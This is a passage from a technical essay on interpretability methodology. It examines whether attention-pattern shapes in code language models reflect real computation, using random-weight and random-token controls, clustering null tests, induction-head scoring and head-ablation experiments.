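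Untrained attention patterns are usually close to flat. BERT's weights are initialized randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02, and its base version uses vectors of 768 entries. If those entries have a variance of about one, each entry of a query or key has a standard deviation of $0.02\times\sqrt{768}\approx0.55$. The score of a pair of tokens, after division by the square root of the head dimension, then has a standard deviation of about 0.31. A token whose score is one standard deviation above the average therefore gets only $e^{0.31}\approx1.36$ times the weight of a token with an average score.

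Random weights can also produce sharp patterns if they are large enough. Heap's group matched the size of its random weights to that of the trained weights. If matching made the query and key weights three times as large as in the calculation, the scores would be nine times as large, and the ratio of 1.36 would become about 16. A study that uses a randomised-weight control therefore has to report how large the random weights were.

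Repetition in Java code could produce shapes in the attention pattern of even an untrained model. Leaving aside positional encoding, a score in the first layer depends only on the two tokens involved. If a program contains the same line twice, the scores between the second copy and the first are identical to the scores within the first copy. Repeated brackets and variable names would add smaller repeats, so the pattern could have a faint grid of blocks. Uniform random tokens seldom repeat, so the grid would vanish on random input even if the model had learned nothing. Rotary encoding would blur the grid, and there is no particular reason its blocks would have the bright diagonals seen in the code models' squares. Still, the random-token test can't rule out this explanation, while a few passes through an untrained model could.

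Other studies of untrained models measure influence, which is how much one token affects another's vector after all the layers. With flat attention over four tokens, the last token gives each position a weight of 0.25 in one layer. After two such layers, 0.52 of what it receives comes from the first token and only 0.06 from itself. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that the causal mask favours early positions in this way in deep networks.

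Real models also add each token's own vector back after every layer, which restores the influence of the last token and produces a U-shape, with strong influence at both ends and little in the middle. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found this U-shape in untrained versions of Qwen2 and GPT-2. The shape was identical with and without rotary encoding.

In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li (2026) found a difference between positions in randomly initialised transformers and linked it causally to attention sinks. But in Gu and colleagues' training runs, sinks appeared only after at least 1,000 steps. So the architecture may provide an asymmetry that training turns into a sink. If so, a randomised-weight control would show no sink even though the architecture is part of the cause.

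### Why random weights are a low bar

The main objection to this view is that random weights remove everything the model has learned, so passing this control proves little. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* agrees and calls ruling out artefacts that also appear with random weights "a low bar". If squares appeared in trained models and never in models with random weights, researchers could conclude that training produces them. They could conclude the same about slashes and sinks, and about a head that has learned to attend between line breaks without using the result.

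A randomised-weight control also does little to raise the earlier limit on the likelihood ratio, which depends on how many shapes are incidental. The control can identify shapes that come from the architecture, but it cannot distinguish computational shapes from incidental ones that result from training, because both would disappear under random weights.

Some methods fail even this test, and a failure is much more informative than a pass. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, give the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. A 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues found that many of the methods produced nearly identical maps after all of the network's weights were reinitialised. Leavitt and Morcos think the maps' visual appeal helped to hide the problem. They also warn that people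 who inspect images by eye can pick examples that reinforce what they already believe, and the same risk applies to squares in attention patterns.

Researchers can make the control stricter by randomising less of the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several options, including reinitialising a single block of the network and using checkpoints from partway through training. For squares, researchers could randomise only the query and key weights of the head that produces them. If squares still appeared, the vectors entering the head would already fall into distinct runs, and almost any query and key weights would reveal them. If the squares vanished, the head's learned query and key weights would be necessary to produce them. Researchers would learn more about the head from either result than from a comparison with a fully random model, and they would not need to do any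 new training.

### How clustering can create groups

The analysis can produce false structure even when the model is sound. Katzy and colleagues grouped patterns with UMAP and HDBSCAN, and both methods can return clusters from data that has no groups.

UMAP begins by finding each point's nearest neighbours, usually 15 of them. It then gives the link from point $i$ to its neighbour $j$ a weight of

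$$w_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them and $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour. The scale $\sigma_i$ is different for each point, and UMAP sets it so that every point's links have the same total weight. It then combines the links in both directions and arranges the points in fewer dimensions, pulling linked points together and pushing randomly chosen other points apart.

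Because each point has its own scale, a point with neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 3 gets the same link weights as a point with neighbours at 10, 20 and 30. UMAP therefore discards much of the information about which regions were crowded. This is awkward because HDBSCAN, the next step, defines clusters by how crowded they are.

HDBSCAN measures crowding at each point by the distance to, say, its fifth-nearest neighbour. It treats two points as at least as far apart as the larger of their two crowding distances, which keeps isolated points away from everything else. It links all the points in the shortest possible network, then removes the links, longest first. As the network breaks up, HDBSCAN ignores fragments below a minimum size and keeps the groups that persist over the widest range of distances. It labels points outside these groups "noise", which here is unrelated to random tokens.

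If 110,000 points are scattered at random, some regions will still be more crowded than others. If we divide the space into 11,000 equal cells, with an average of ten points each, about 38 cells will contain 20 or more points by chance. UMAP can tighten these clumps and widen the thin areas around them, and HDBSCAN may then find dense groups that UMAP partly created. Small neighbourhoods and a small minimum cluster size make this more likely, and the default minimum in the widely used Python version of HDBSCAN is only five.

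The method can also split patterns that vary gradually, such as a head's diagonal that might fade smoothly from bright to dim across inputs. By default, the same software never returns the whole dataset as one cluster, so a head that always produced the same shape would come out as two or more clusters or as a mass of unassigned points. This matters for Katzy and colleagues' comparison of models because they take a larger number of clusters in some heads as a sign that those heads are more specialised. They report no settings for either method except that UMAP reduced the data to 8 dimensions, and no test on data without groups.

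AP-MAE describes each pattern with 512 numbers. A researcher could easily build such a test by shuffling each number separately across all of a head's patterns. Each number would keep its range of values, but the combinations that define a shape would disappear. Clustering with the same UMAP and HDBSCAN settings should then reveal far less structure. With 19 shuffled datasets, the lowest possible p-value under the formula from the random-model test would be 1/20, or 0.05.

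If a head had eight clusters and its shuffled versions had between five and eleven, the eight would be little evidence of real grouping. If the shuffled versions never had more than two, the grouping would reflect something in how the numbers combine, but that could still be smooth variation. A stricter control would draw artificial patterns from a single bell-shaped distribution with the same correlations as the real data.

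### What a stability test leaves open

Researchers more often check clusters by testing whether they reappear when the data change. Guan, Leng and Li (2020) did this for the 384 heads of BERT-large in *How Far Does BERT Look At*. They described each head by 21 numbers: its average attention to the current token, to four kinds of special token or punctuation mark, and to tokens in 16 distance bands. They averaged these numbers over 1,000 samples from a question-answering dataset.

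Guan and colleagues grouped the heads using k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. With four centres, the method found diagonal heads, vertical heads, heads with widely spread attention, and heads that mixed spread-out attention with vertical stripes. To test stability, they fitted the clusters ten times, each time on a random half of the data. Between 94% and 96% of heads stayed in the same cluster across all ten fits, both in the pretrained model and in three versions trained further on particular tasks.

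These figures should be compared with a null model, such as 384 points spaced evenly along a line, with no groups. If k-means divides these points into two clusters, it puts the boundary near the middle every time, and by a rough calculation about 95% of the points stay on the same side in all ten fits. With four clusters, the three boundaries move more, and the figure drops to about 75%. Guan's result for four clusters is well above that, so BERT's heads are probably not spread out so evenly.

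The test gets easier to pass as the data grow, because the cluster boundaries move less when there are more points. With 110,000 points, as in each of Katzy and colleagues' clusterings, the same featureless line would score over 98% with four clusters. HDBSCAN would not behave exactly the same way, but a high stability score at that scale would be weak evidence that the groups are real.

Stability doesn't settle the number of groups either, since Guan and colleagues report that three or five clusters were also stable. They chose four because a two-dimensional plot appeared to show four groups and because people could tell the resulting shapes apart. A group would also be just as stable if the architecture or the encoder had caused it. Their measurements further limited what they could find. Averages over distance separate diagonals from spread-out attention, but they discard where in the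 text the attention occurs, so two heads with squares in different places could get nearly the same 21 numbers.

### Patterns the encoder has not seen

Katzy and colleagues trained AP-MAE only on patterns from correct predictions. They excluded patterns from wrong predictions as a precaution, because extreme attention values could prevent training from succeeding and they didn't know whether wrong predictions came with abnormal patterns. For each head, however, they clustered 110,000 patterns, of which 50,000 came from correct predictions on code, 50,000 from wrong predictions and 10,000 from random tokens. Over half therefore came from conditions that were absent from the encoder's training.

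Unfamiliar patterns could distort the clusters in two ways. The encoder might lose whatever makes a pattern unusual, so that noise patterns are grouped with the code patterns and look more normal than they are. Or it might give very different unfamiliar patterns similar descriptions, so that they form a cluster despite having little in common. The encoder can therefore make a shape seem to survive noise or disappear, regardless of what the head is doing.

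The patterns from wrong predictions, which come from real Java but were also left out of training, offer a partial check. If they mix freely with the patterns from correct predictions, being left out of training is not enough to push a pattern into a separate cluster. A more direct check would be to retrain the encoder with some random-token patterns included and see whether the clusters change. Researchers could also avoid the encoder by measuring simple properties of each pattern, as Guan's group did, but the measurements would have to detect squares.

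### Counting noise patterns in a cluster

Once the clusters have passed such checks, researchers can use them to measure the effect of noise. Random-token inputs supply one in eleven of each head's patterns. If a head ignored the difference between Java and random tokens, a cluster of 5,000 patterns should contain about 5,000/11 ≈ 455 from random tokens. Here are three possible counts:

| Random-token patterns in the cluster | Share of all random-token patterns | Share of all Java patterns | Ratio |
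|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.0% | 0 |
| 455 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 1 |
| 3,000 | 30% | 2.0% | 15 |

A count of 0 would mean the head makes this shape on Java but not on random tokens. Katzy and colleagues' argument depends on this result for the clusters with squares. It would be much better evidence than five images, although the shape could still be incidental, or the encoder could have placed similar noise patterns elsewhere.

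A count of 455 means the shape is equally common on both kinds of input. For a cluster of squares, this count would be strong evidence against the idea that squares mark work on the program, but a cluster of slashes with the same count might still come from a head that carries useful information.

A count of 3,000 means that random tokens make the shape far more likely. The head might be putting its attention on a sink because nothing in the input triggers its usual behaviour, or the cluster might be a mix of patterns that the encoder represents poorly. A random sample of the images should show which, since sinks would appear as similar stripes and a mix of patterns would not.

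Statistical significance is a poor guide to these counts because the samples are so large. If cluster membership did not depend on the type of input, the count would vary around 455 with a standard deviation of about 20. A count of 500 would be significant at the usual threshold, with a p-value of about 0.02, even though the shape would be only 1.1 times as common on random tokens as on Java.

Correcting for the number of tests doesn't solve this. If the largest model had five clusters in each of its 1,920 heads, there would be 9,600 tests, and about 480 would pass the usual threshold by chance. Dividing the threshold by 9,600 would remove nearly all of these false results, but a count of 550 would still pass, even though its ratio is only about 1.2. Reporting the ratio for every cluster and deciding in advance how large a difference matters is more useful.

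The ten Java tasks provide a natural scale for that decision. If each contributed between 200 and 900 patterns to some cluster, a random-token count of 300 would be within the normal range for Java, even though it is nearly eight standard deviations below 455.

The count should also include the patterns that HDBSCAN leaves unassigned. If 9,000 of the 10,000 random-token patterns were unassigned, only 1,000 would remain across all the head's clusters. Almost every shape would then seem less common with random tokens, even slashes still plainly visible in the images.

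## Whether behaviour on random tokens shows what a head does on ordinary text

Random tokens are most useful when researchers add a known pattern to them and check whether a head responds to it. Researchers who test for induction heads, for example, repeat the random tokens, so they know in advance where a head that detects repetition should attend. Katzy and colleagues added no pattern to their noise inputs, so they could only see which attention shapes were missing.

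### Planting a repetition

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise the model's score for the token it attends to (copying).

Suppose a researcher draws 25 random tokens and repeats them once. The 7th token then occurs again at position 32. A head that matches prefixes attends from position 32 to position 8, which is 24 places back. The distance is the same for every token in the second copy, so the researcher can score a head by averaging its weights along one line of the pattern:

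$$\text{prefix-matching score}=\frac{1}{25}\sum_{i=26}^{50}A_{i,\,i-24}.$$

If a head spread its attention evenly, the weight on the correct token would be 1/26, or about 4%, at the start of the second copy and 1/50, or 2%, at the end, with an average of 2.7%. A perfect induction head would score 100%.

The test has to measure attention at the exact distance. The earlier copy of the token is 25 places back, and a head that attends there detects duplicates without attending to the tokens that followed them. *Attention sink*, a blog post that runs this test on GPT-2, gives a formula for 25 places back, although its code uses 24.

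Olsson and colleagues repeated their 25 tokens four times after a start-of-sequence token, and averaged each score over 10 sequences. They left out the most and least common tokens.

### Why noise helps here

In ordinary text, a head could attend to the same token as an induction head without detecting any repetition. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, a head might attend from the second "cat" to "sat" because the two words often occur together in the training data. Olsson and colleagues chose random tokens to rule out this explanation.

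A random sequence contains no phrase the model could have memorised, and one this short rarely repeats a token by chance. The first copy also works as a control, because its tokens have no earlier occurrence to match.

A head that always attends 24 places back, like the slash heads described earlier, would also get a perfect score without matching any tokens. Researchers can rule this out by changing the length of the repeated sequence. With 40 tokens, an induction head attends 39 places back, while a slash head still attends 24 places back.

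*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that the top head in each of eight small open models scored between 0.869 and 0.978, far above the chance rate of about 0.011 for the paper's inputs. Low scores are harder to interpret. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), the top score in a model with random weights was 0.076. It rose to 0.122 when the researchers inserted the output of a layer from a partly trained model, which contained information about previous tokens. The heads that produced this score were still untrained, so a score near 0.1 doesn't show that a head has learned to match prefixes.

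Researchers also disagree about whether prefix matching is enough to identify induction heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that it is, because nearly all heads can copy to some extent, so the copying score separates them less cleanly. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) instead required heads to be in the top 5% on both scores. About 51 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pass the cut-off for prefix matching, but only 7 pass both.

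### Comparing a score with uniform attention

A weight of 20% on the right token is more impressive in a long sequence than in a short one. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, adjusts for this with a selectivity score, which divides the attention a head gives to the target by the share it would get if attention were uniform:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\text{attention to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)}.$$

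Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the context and $k$ is the number of target positions. Xu counts a head as part of a model's induction circuit if its selectivity is at least 50. The test inputs have 256 tokens and one target. Uniform attention would give the target 1/255 of the head's attention, or 0.39%, so a head needs to give it about 20% to qualify.

This threshold doesn't transfer to short inputs. In a context of 50 tokens, a head that put all its attention on the target would have a selectivity of only 49. Papers that report selectivity therefore need to report the input length too.

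Uniform attention also poorly describes what most tokens receive, because many heads have a sink. Suppose a head gives 88% of its weight to the first of 256 tokens, 2% to the target and 10% to the other 254 together. The target gets about 5 times its uniform share but 51 times as much as a typical token outside the sink. To see what unrelated positions receive, Xu also measured attention to randomly chosen targets, 500 times per model. In every model checked, a selectivity of 2 was above the 99th percentile of these measurements, so the threshold of 50 is much stricter than ruling out chance requires.

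### What the same heads do on text

A high score shows that a head can detect repetition. It doesn't show how much of the head's work on ordinary text consists of this. Olsson and colleagues describe three heads from a model with 13 billion parameters, all of which pass the random-token test:

| Behaviour on text | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Copies repeated phrases | 0.75 | 0.89 |
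| Translates between English, French and German | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Matches lines that follow the same template | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Of the three heads, the one that behaves most literally has the lowest prefix-matching score, so the score is a poor guide to how literal a head is. The third head matches lines by the kinds of words in them. At "January bird", for example, it attends mainly to the earlier line "April fish", which also has a month and an animal, rather than to "grey bird". Across similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct positions. The random-token test would correctly identify this head as an induction head but would not show that it can match lines in this way.

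In a replication published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports how his colleagues estimated the share of a head's contribution that simple repetition explains. They replaced the attention of induction heads in two-layer models with a fixed rule of attending to exact matches and to the first token. This recovered about 65% of the prediction accuracy that the model lost when they removed the head. Adding matches on two consecutive tokens recovered another 10%. About a quarter of the head's contribution therefore came from something else, even in these small models.

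Matches longer than one token also matter in larger models. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured where Mistral-7B attends in 100 2,048-token passages of prose and found that attention to an earlier match grows exponentially with the number of matching tokens. The repeated sequence can't be used to detect this, because every match is long after the first few tokens of the second copy. A head that needed three matching tokens would miss only the first two of the 25 queries and could still score 0.92. The same head would fail on Xu's inputs, which place a single pair of tokens, A and B, in random filler and repeat only A at the end. Two random-token tests can therefore give different results about whether a head performs induction.

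Some heads that pass the random-token test are also inactive on most text. *Attention sink* selected the heads in GPT-2 that scored at least 0.4 on repeated random tokens, then gave the model a 128-token excerpt from the Pile, a large collection of texts. The selected heads put nearly all their attention on the first token. One excerpt isn't enough to establish how often these heads are active, but the result is consistent with the earlier finding that ordinary text seldom contains the repetition induction heads respond to.

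### Copying without matching tokens

Language models rely on induction heads to predict tokens in synthetic sequences. When *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed these heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the models' predictions fell to chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

On meaningful text, a model can also copy whole words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which one model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that do this. They ran each model on a prompt with a repeated sequence and on a corrupted prompt without the repetition. They then moved one head's output from the first run into the second, just before the word was due to appear again, and measured the change in the probability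 of the word's second token. A head that raised this probability was probably carrying the whole word, because a head that copied one token at a time would have raised the probability of the first token. They found ordinary induction heads the same way, but used random tokens instead of words and measured the probability of the next token.

The two scores were uncorrelated in all four models, and few heads ranked near the top on both. The word-copying heads attend to the end of the earlier word rather than to its first token. After an adjustment for the size of the value vectors, some of them gave up to 0.20 of their attention to the correct next token on random tokens. That is well above uniform attention but half of the 0.4 threshold in *Attention sink*, so a researcher using such a threshold could easily miss them.

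Removing heads confirmed that the difference between token-copying and word-copying heads matters. Without its token-copying heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy nonsense sequences, but it could still translate words and copy lists of English words. Without its word-copying heads, it could still copy nonsense but got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms. The results for Pythia were less clear. When Llama-3-8b was asked to repeat a short Python program with 32 of its token-copying heads removed, it rewrote the program's loop as an equivalent single line. This suggests that heads the random-token test doesn't detect can matter for code as well.

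### Features that noise does not supply

The heads that Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examine in *HeadVis* are even harder to study with random tokens. HeadVis is an Anthropic tool for inspecting attention heads over a wide range of text, and the group used it on the company's model Claude Haiku 3.5. Its induction score is like the one above but is computed on ordinary text. The score therefore shows how heads behave on the inputs they normally receive, but it lacks the protection that random tokens provide against memorised phrases.

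Even on ordinary text, the score counts only exact matches between tokens, and the group found heads that match in other ways. In a poem, one head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". To find out why, the group divided the attention score into contributions from individual features of the model's internal vectors. The largest contribution came from a pair of features, one for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. Other heads match words across languages, or match "aunt" with "uncle".

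Some of these heads may still pass a random-token test. The translation head in Olsson's table scored 0.85, perhaps because a repeated token is the closest possible match for itself. The rhyming head also performs some literal induction. But random tokens contain no verse, so passing the test would give a researcher no reason to suspect that the head responds to rhyme. Luger and colleagues don't report how their heads score on random tokens.

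Another head in Haiku 3.5 has three behaviours with no obvious connection:

- It attends from the end of a year to its beginning, for example from "776" to "1" in 1776.
- It attends between the parts of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".
- It attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model track the length of a line.

Earlier work had studied only the line breaks. When the group tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a narrower range than the examples suggested.

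Random tokens would almost never trigger it. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (an illustrative figure), the chance that a given pair of adjacent tokens is "1" followed by one of the 987 suitable endings is about 1 in 2.5 million. Only about one in 10,000 random inputs of 256 tokens would contain such a pair, which amounts to one input in the whole noise task for each of Katzy and colleagues' models, if their vocabulary divided years in the same way. Repeating a random sequence wouldn't help, since the behaviour doesn't depend on repetition.

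In a third case, the tokens alone are misleading about what a head responds to. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and had written information about Zambia into the vector for "a". The later head responded to this information. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the later head's attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. It was 0.10 with Lusaka, the Zambian capital, and the median was 0.27 with 51 other African countries.

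The head seems to connect a place with something that doesn't belong to it. The group tested this with 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. The country's name attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The relation also appeared in the head's weights, which made a country's query point away from the keys of its own cities. But many of the ordinary passages where the head was most active don't fit this description, so the group considers its account incomplete.

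These sentences were artificial too. The group got the idea from ordinary text and then wrote simple inputs to test it. Random tokens could not have suggested the idea, because an earlier head can write information about Zambia into the word "a" only when the passage is about Zambia.

### Presence and absence are unequal evidence

If a head responds to a pattern planted in random tokens, that is good evidence that it has a mechanism for detecting the pattern. If it doesn't respond, it may lack the mechanism, or the mechanism may depend on features that the random tokens didn't contain. The missing feature can be as simple as a marker at the start of the sequence. Olsson and colleagues note that, without one, some heads that matched prefixes in real data would score abnormally low on random sequences.

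Passing the repeated-token test can be much stronger evidence about a head than failing it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 of a model's 1,000 heads match new text with earlier text by token, meaning or sound. If 60 of these pass the test, along with 9 of the other 900 heads, then passing multiplies the odds that a head is one of the 100 by 60, raising the probability from 10% to 87%. Failing divides the odds by only about 2.5, lowering the probability from 10% to 4%. The heads that fail still include 40 of the 100 the researcher wanted to find.

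A head's failure to show a pattern on random tokens is more informative when the hypothesis is narrow. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* identified ten heads that respond to a user's opinion, and tested whether they were just induction heads copying what the user had written. The researchers gave the model 30 sequences, each made of 50 random tokens repeated once, and concluded that the ten were not induction heads. Random tokens suit this test because literal copying should work on any tokens. The same result would be weak evidence against the idea that the heads match the user's opinion with earlier text by meaning.

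Neuroscientists had a similar dispute about vision. *In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) argues that researchers should use artificial images, such as bars and gratings, to build models of visual neurons, and use natural scenes only to test them. Many features occur together in a natural scene, so it is difficult to tell which one a neuron responded to. *A natural approach to studying vision* (Felsen and Dan, 2005) responds to the field's reliance on simple images by arguing that natural ones are vital for understanding how the visual system works. In support of this view, *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* (Felsen, Touryan and colleagues, 2005) reports that one class of neurons, complex cells, was much more sensitive to its preferred features in natural images than in random ones. Another class, simple cells, showed no such difference. The two sides partly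 agreed. Rust and Movshon accepted that natural images may be the only way to begin studying poorly understood neurons in higher brain areas. Rust and Dan also both co-wrote *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005), which sets the goal of predicting responses to any image, natural or not.

### Planting patterns in the code models' noise

Heads in the middle of a language model are more like those poorly understood neurons, so ordinary text is a better source of hypotheses about them. Random tokens become useful once a researcher has a specific pattern to plant in them. Katzy and colleagues compared their cluster of strong diagonals to an induction head, and they could test that hypothesis by filling the first half of a 256-token input with random tokens and repeating them in the second half. An induction head would produce a line 127 places back,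 and the line would move to 99 places back if they repeated 100 tokens instead.

The published noise images give some reason to doubt the comparison. One of the five closely resembled the diagonal cluster, although an induction head would find almost nothing to match in noise without a planted repetition. If the same kind of head produced both, it more likely attends by distance than by matching tokens.

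There is no comparable hypothesis yet for the squares, only a suggestion that they depend on line breaks and brackets. A researcher could examine Java files to see which tokens lie at the edges of a head's squares, then use a feature analysis like the one in HeadVis to check whether the head responds to those tokens or to information that earlier heads have added at those positions. Random tokens with the delimiters left in place would be a fair test if the head responds to the delimiters themselves. If it responds to the added information, the inputs would need enough real code for the earlier heads to produce it.

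## Whether patterns that vanish under noise matter to the output

In its strongest sense, "meaningful computation" means that a head with squares computes something the model then uses to predict the missing code. Comparing attention patterns can't establish this, however good the control inputs are. Researchers have to change the head and see how the predictions change. Katzy and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, but they didn't choose the heads by how their patterns responded to noise.

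### From a pattern to an effect

An attention pattern shows where a head reads, but the head's effect also depends on the values there and on a further step. After the head has averaged the values, the model multiplies the result by another learned matrix, $W_O$, and adds it to the token's vector. If the weights in row $i$ change from $A_{ij}$ to $A'_{ij}$, the head's contribution changes by

$$\sum_j\left(A'_{ij}-A_{ij}\right)v_j\,W_O,$$

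where $v_j$ is the value of token $j$. Both sets of weights sum to one, so anything that all the values have in common cancels out. A square therefore matters only if the tokens inside it have different values from the tokens that would otherwise get the weight.

Suppose a square in an attention pattern shifts 0.3 of a row's weight from tokens with the value vector (1.0, 2.0) to the tokens in the square. If the tokens in the square have the value vector (1.1, 1.9), the row's weighted average changes by only (0.03, −0.03). If they have the value vector (−2.0, 1.0), it changes by (−0.9, −0.3), which is about 22 times as large. The attention pattern would look the same in both cases. Even the larger change might not affect the prediction, because later layers might not use it or another head could cancel it.

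Squares may also receive little attention. On the logarithmic scale that Katzy and colleagues use, a square spanning 20 tokens would stand out clearly if each of those tokens received 0.001 of a row's attention and each neighbouring token received 0.0001. The square would still receive only 2% of the row's attention.

Kadem and Zheng (2026) argue in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that looking at attention is a good way to form hypotheses about a model, but that only intervening on heads can test them.

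### Removing heads from the code models

Katzy and colleagues first trained a separate classifier for each task to predict whether the code model's answer was right. For each input, the classifier received only the cluster that each head's pattern belonged to, not the code or the answer. The classifiers used CatBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. Half of the answers were right, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The classifiers reached between 55% and 60% on identifiers, strings and true-or-false values, and just over 70% on line endings in the largest model.

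The researchers then ranked the heads by their SHAP values, which divide a classifier's prediction among its inputs. Heads at one extreme pushed the classifier towards "correct", those at the other towards "incorrect", and those near zero hardly affected it. The researchers set the outputs of heads from each group to zero, starting with one head and going up to 800 where enough were available. As a baseline, they did the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen heads. Each test used 1,000 predictions the model had originally got right and 1,000 it had got wrong.

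Removing a few heads from either extreme improved accuracy. The largest gain was on line endings in the 15-billion-parameter model, where, across 2,000 predictions, newly correct ones outnumbered newly wrong ones by 271. This is the 13.6% in the paper's abstract. The largest net gain for strings was 112, in the smallest model.

The 13.6% is specific to a sample in which half the original predictions were wrong. If a model normally got 80% of its line endings right, there would be fewer errors to correct, and the same removal would add at most 5.4 percentage points. The gain would be smaller still if the removal also spoiled some correct predictions. For example, if it corrected 321 errors and spoiled 50 correct predictions, the net gain in the test would still be 271, but the 80% model would gain only 2.4 points.

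Removing more heads caused a collapse, in which every prediction that had been right became wrong and none of the wrong ones became right. The number of heads this took depended on the task:

| Model | Task | Heads associated with correct answers | Heads associated with incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters (720 heads) | Strings | 200 | 100 |
| 3 billion parameters (720 heads) | Line endings | 400 | 200 |
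| 7 billion parameters (1,152 heads) | Strings | about 200 | about 200 |
| 7 billion parameters (1,152 heads) | Line endings | about 400 | about 400 |

Removing random heads or heads with SHAP values near zero lowered accuracy gradually. This is good evidence that attention patterns contain information about which heads are critical. The patterns show less clearly whether a head helps or harms, because removing a few heads associated with correct answers also improved accuracy.

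Choosing heads by SHAP value could miss the ones the noise contrast is meant to find. Suppose a head produces squares on every Java file and never on random tokens. Its label is the same whether the model's answer is right or wrong, so the classifier can't use it, and the head gets a SHAP value near zero. A head that always attends to the previous token does too. The noise task would separate these two heads, but the intervention puts them in the same group.

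### Replacing attention with a fixed average

Researchers can test whether a head's attention pattern needs to respond to the input by keeping the head but fixing its pattern. Setting the head's output to zero would instead remove everything the head does. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) fixed the patterns in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, using the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They averaged each head's attention pattern over a collection of texts and used that average for every input. Each head still used the values computed from the current text, so its output continued to vary.

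They left the rest of the model unchanged and trained a small classifier on its internal vectors for each of six language tasks. Fixing every pattern reduced performance by an average of 8% of the original score. Fixing half of them made little difference in almost all cases.

The results for RoBERTa-base show how much of the benefit of attention remained with fixed patterns, which do not depend on the text. The last column gives the gain from fixed patterns as a share of the gain from the original attention, with both gains measured against no attention.

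| Task | Original attention | Fixed patterns | No attention | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Recognising paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Classifying sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
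| Labelling parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |

These shares are rough, especially for paraphrases and parts of speech, where the original attention adds only 0.05 or 0.06. But for finding names, fixed patterns worked nearly as well as the original ones and far better than none. So a pattern that never changes can matter to the output, which supports the view that patterns surviving noise can be real. Comparing sentences depended much more on patterns that respond to the text.

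The average drop of 8% probably understates how much the models use input-dependent attention. Without any attention, the sentiment score was still 0.80, because the added classifier could combine information from different words itself. The classifier could also adapt to the altered vectors, but the model's later layers could not. When the group instead tested the models on predicting hidden words, their pretraining task, the logarithm of perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5. Perplexity measures prediction error, and if the logarithms are natural, it rose to between 2.7 and 4.5 times its original value.

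Hassid and colleagues think the models' performance fell more on predicting hidden words because they had specialised in that task, not because it requires more attention. They cite ELECTRA, which had a different pretraining task and whose log perplexity rose by only 0.44. But ELECTRA was already much worse at predicting hidden words, so its performance also had less room to fall. This uncertainty affects how to interpret the code models' results, because filling gaps in Java was their pretraining task.

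### Fixed patterns in newer models

Hassid's group also found that better models lost more performance when all their patterns were fixed, so results from BERT may not carry over to current models. The most direct newer test is *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (Li, Tai and colleagues, 2026). They measured how much each head's pattern varied across ordinary texts, then fixed the patterns that varied least. In Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, they fixed 10% of the heads without further training. Accuracy on five tasks changed by between −1.13 and +0.33 percentage points, averaging −0.37. Fixing 20% or 30% caused larger losses.

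Their main experiments fixed attention patterns during training. In a model with 124 million parameters, fixing the patterns of a quarter of the heads halfway through training raised the final perplexity by about 0.8%. In a separate comparison of timing, fixing patterns between 25% and 60% of the way through training raised perplexity by about 0.7%, while fixing them at the end raised it by 8.2%. The trained model was using the variation in these patterns, although a model that continued training after the change could largely adapt to losing it.

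The group also compared different ways of treating half of the heads halfway through training, with the same amount of training text:

| Treatment of half the heads | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Fix the patterns that vary least | 2.5% |
| Remove the heads whose patterns vary least | 3.0% |
| Fix the patterns of randomly chosen heads | 3.6% |

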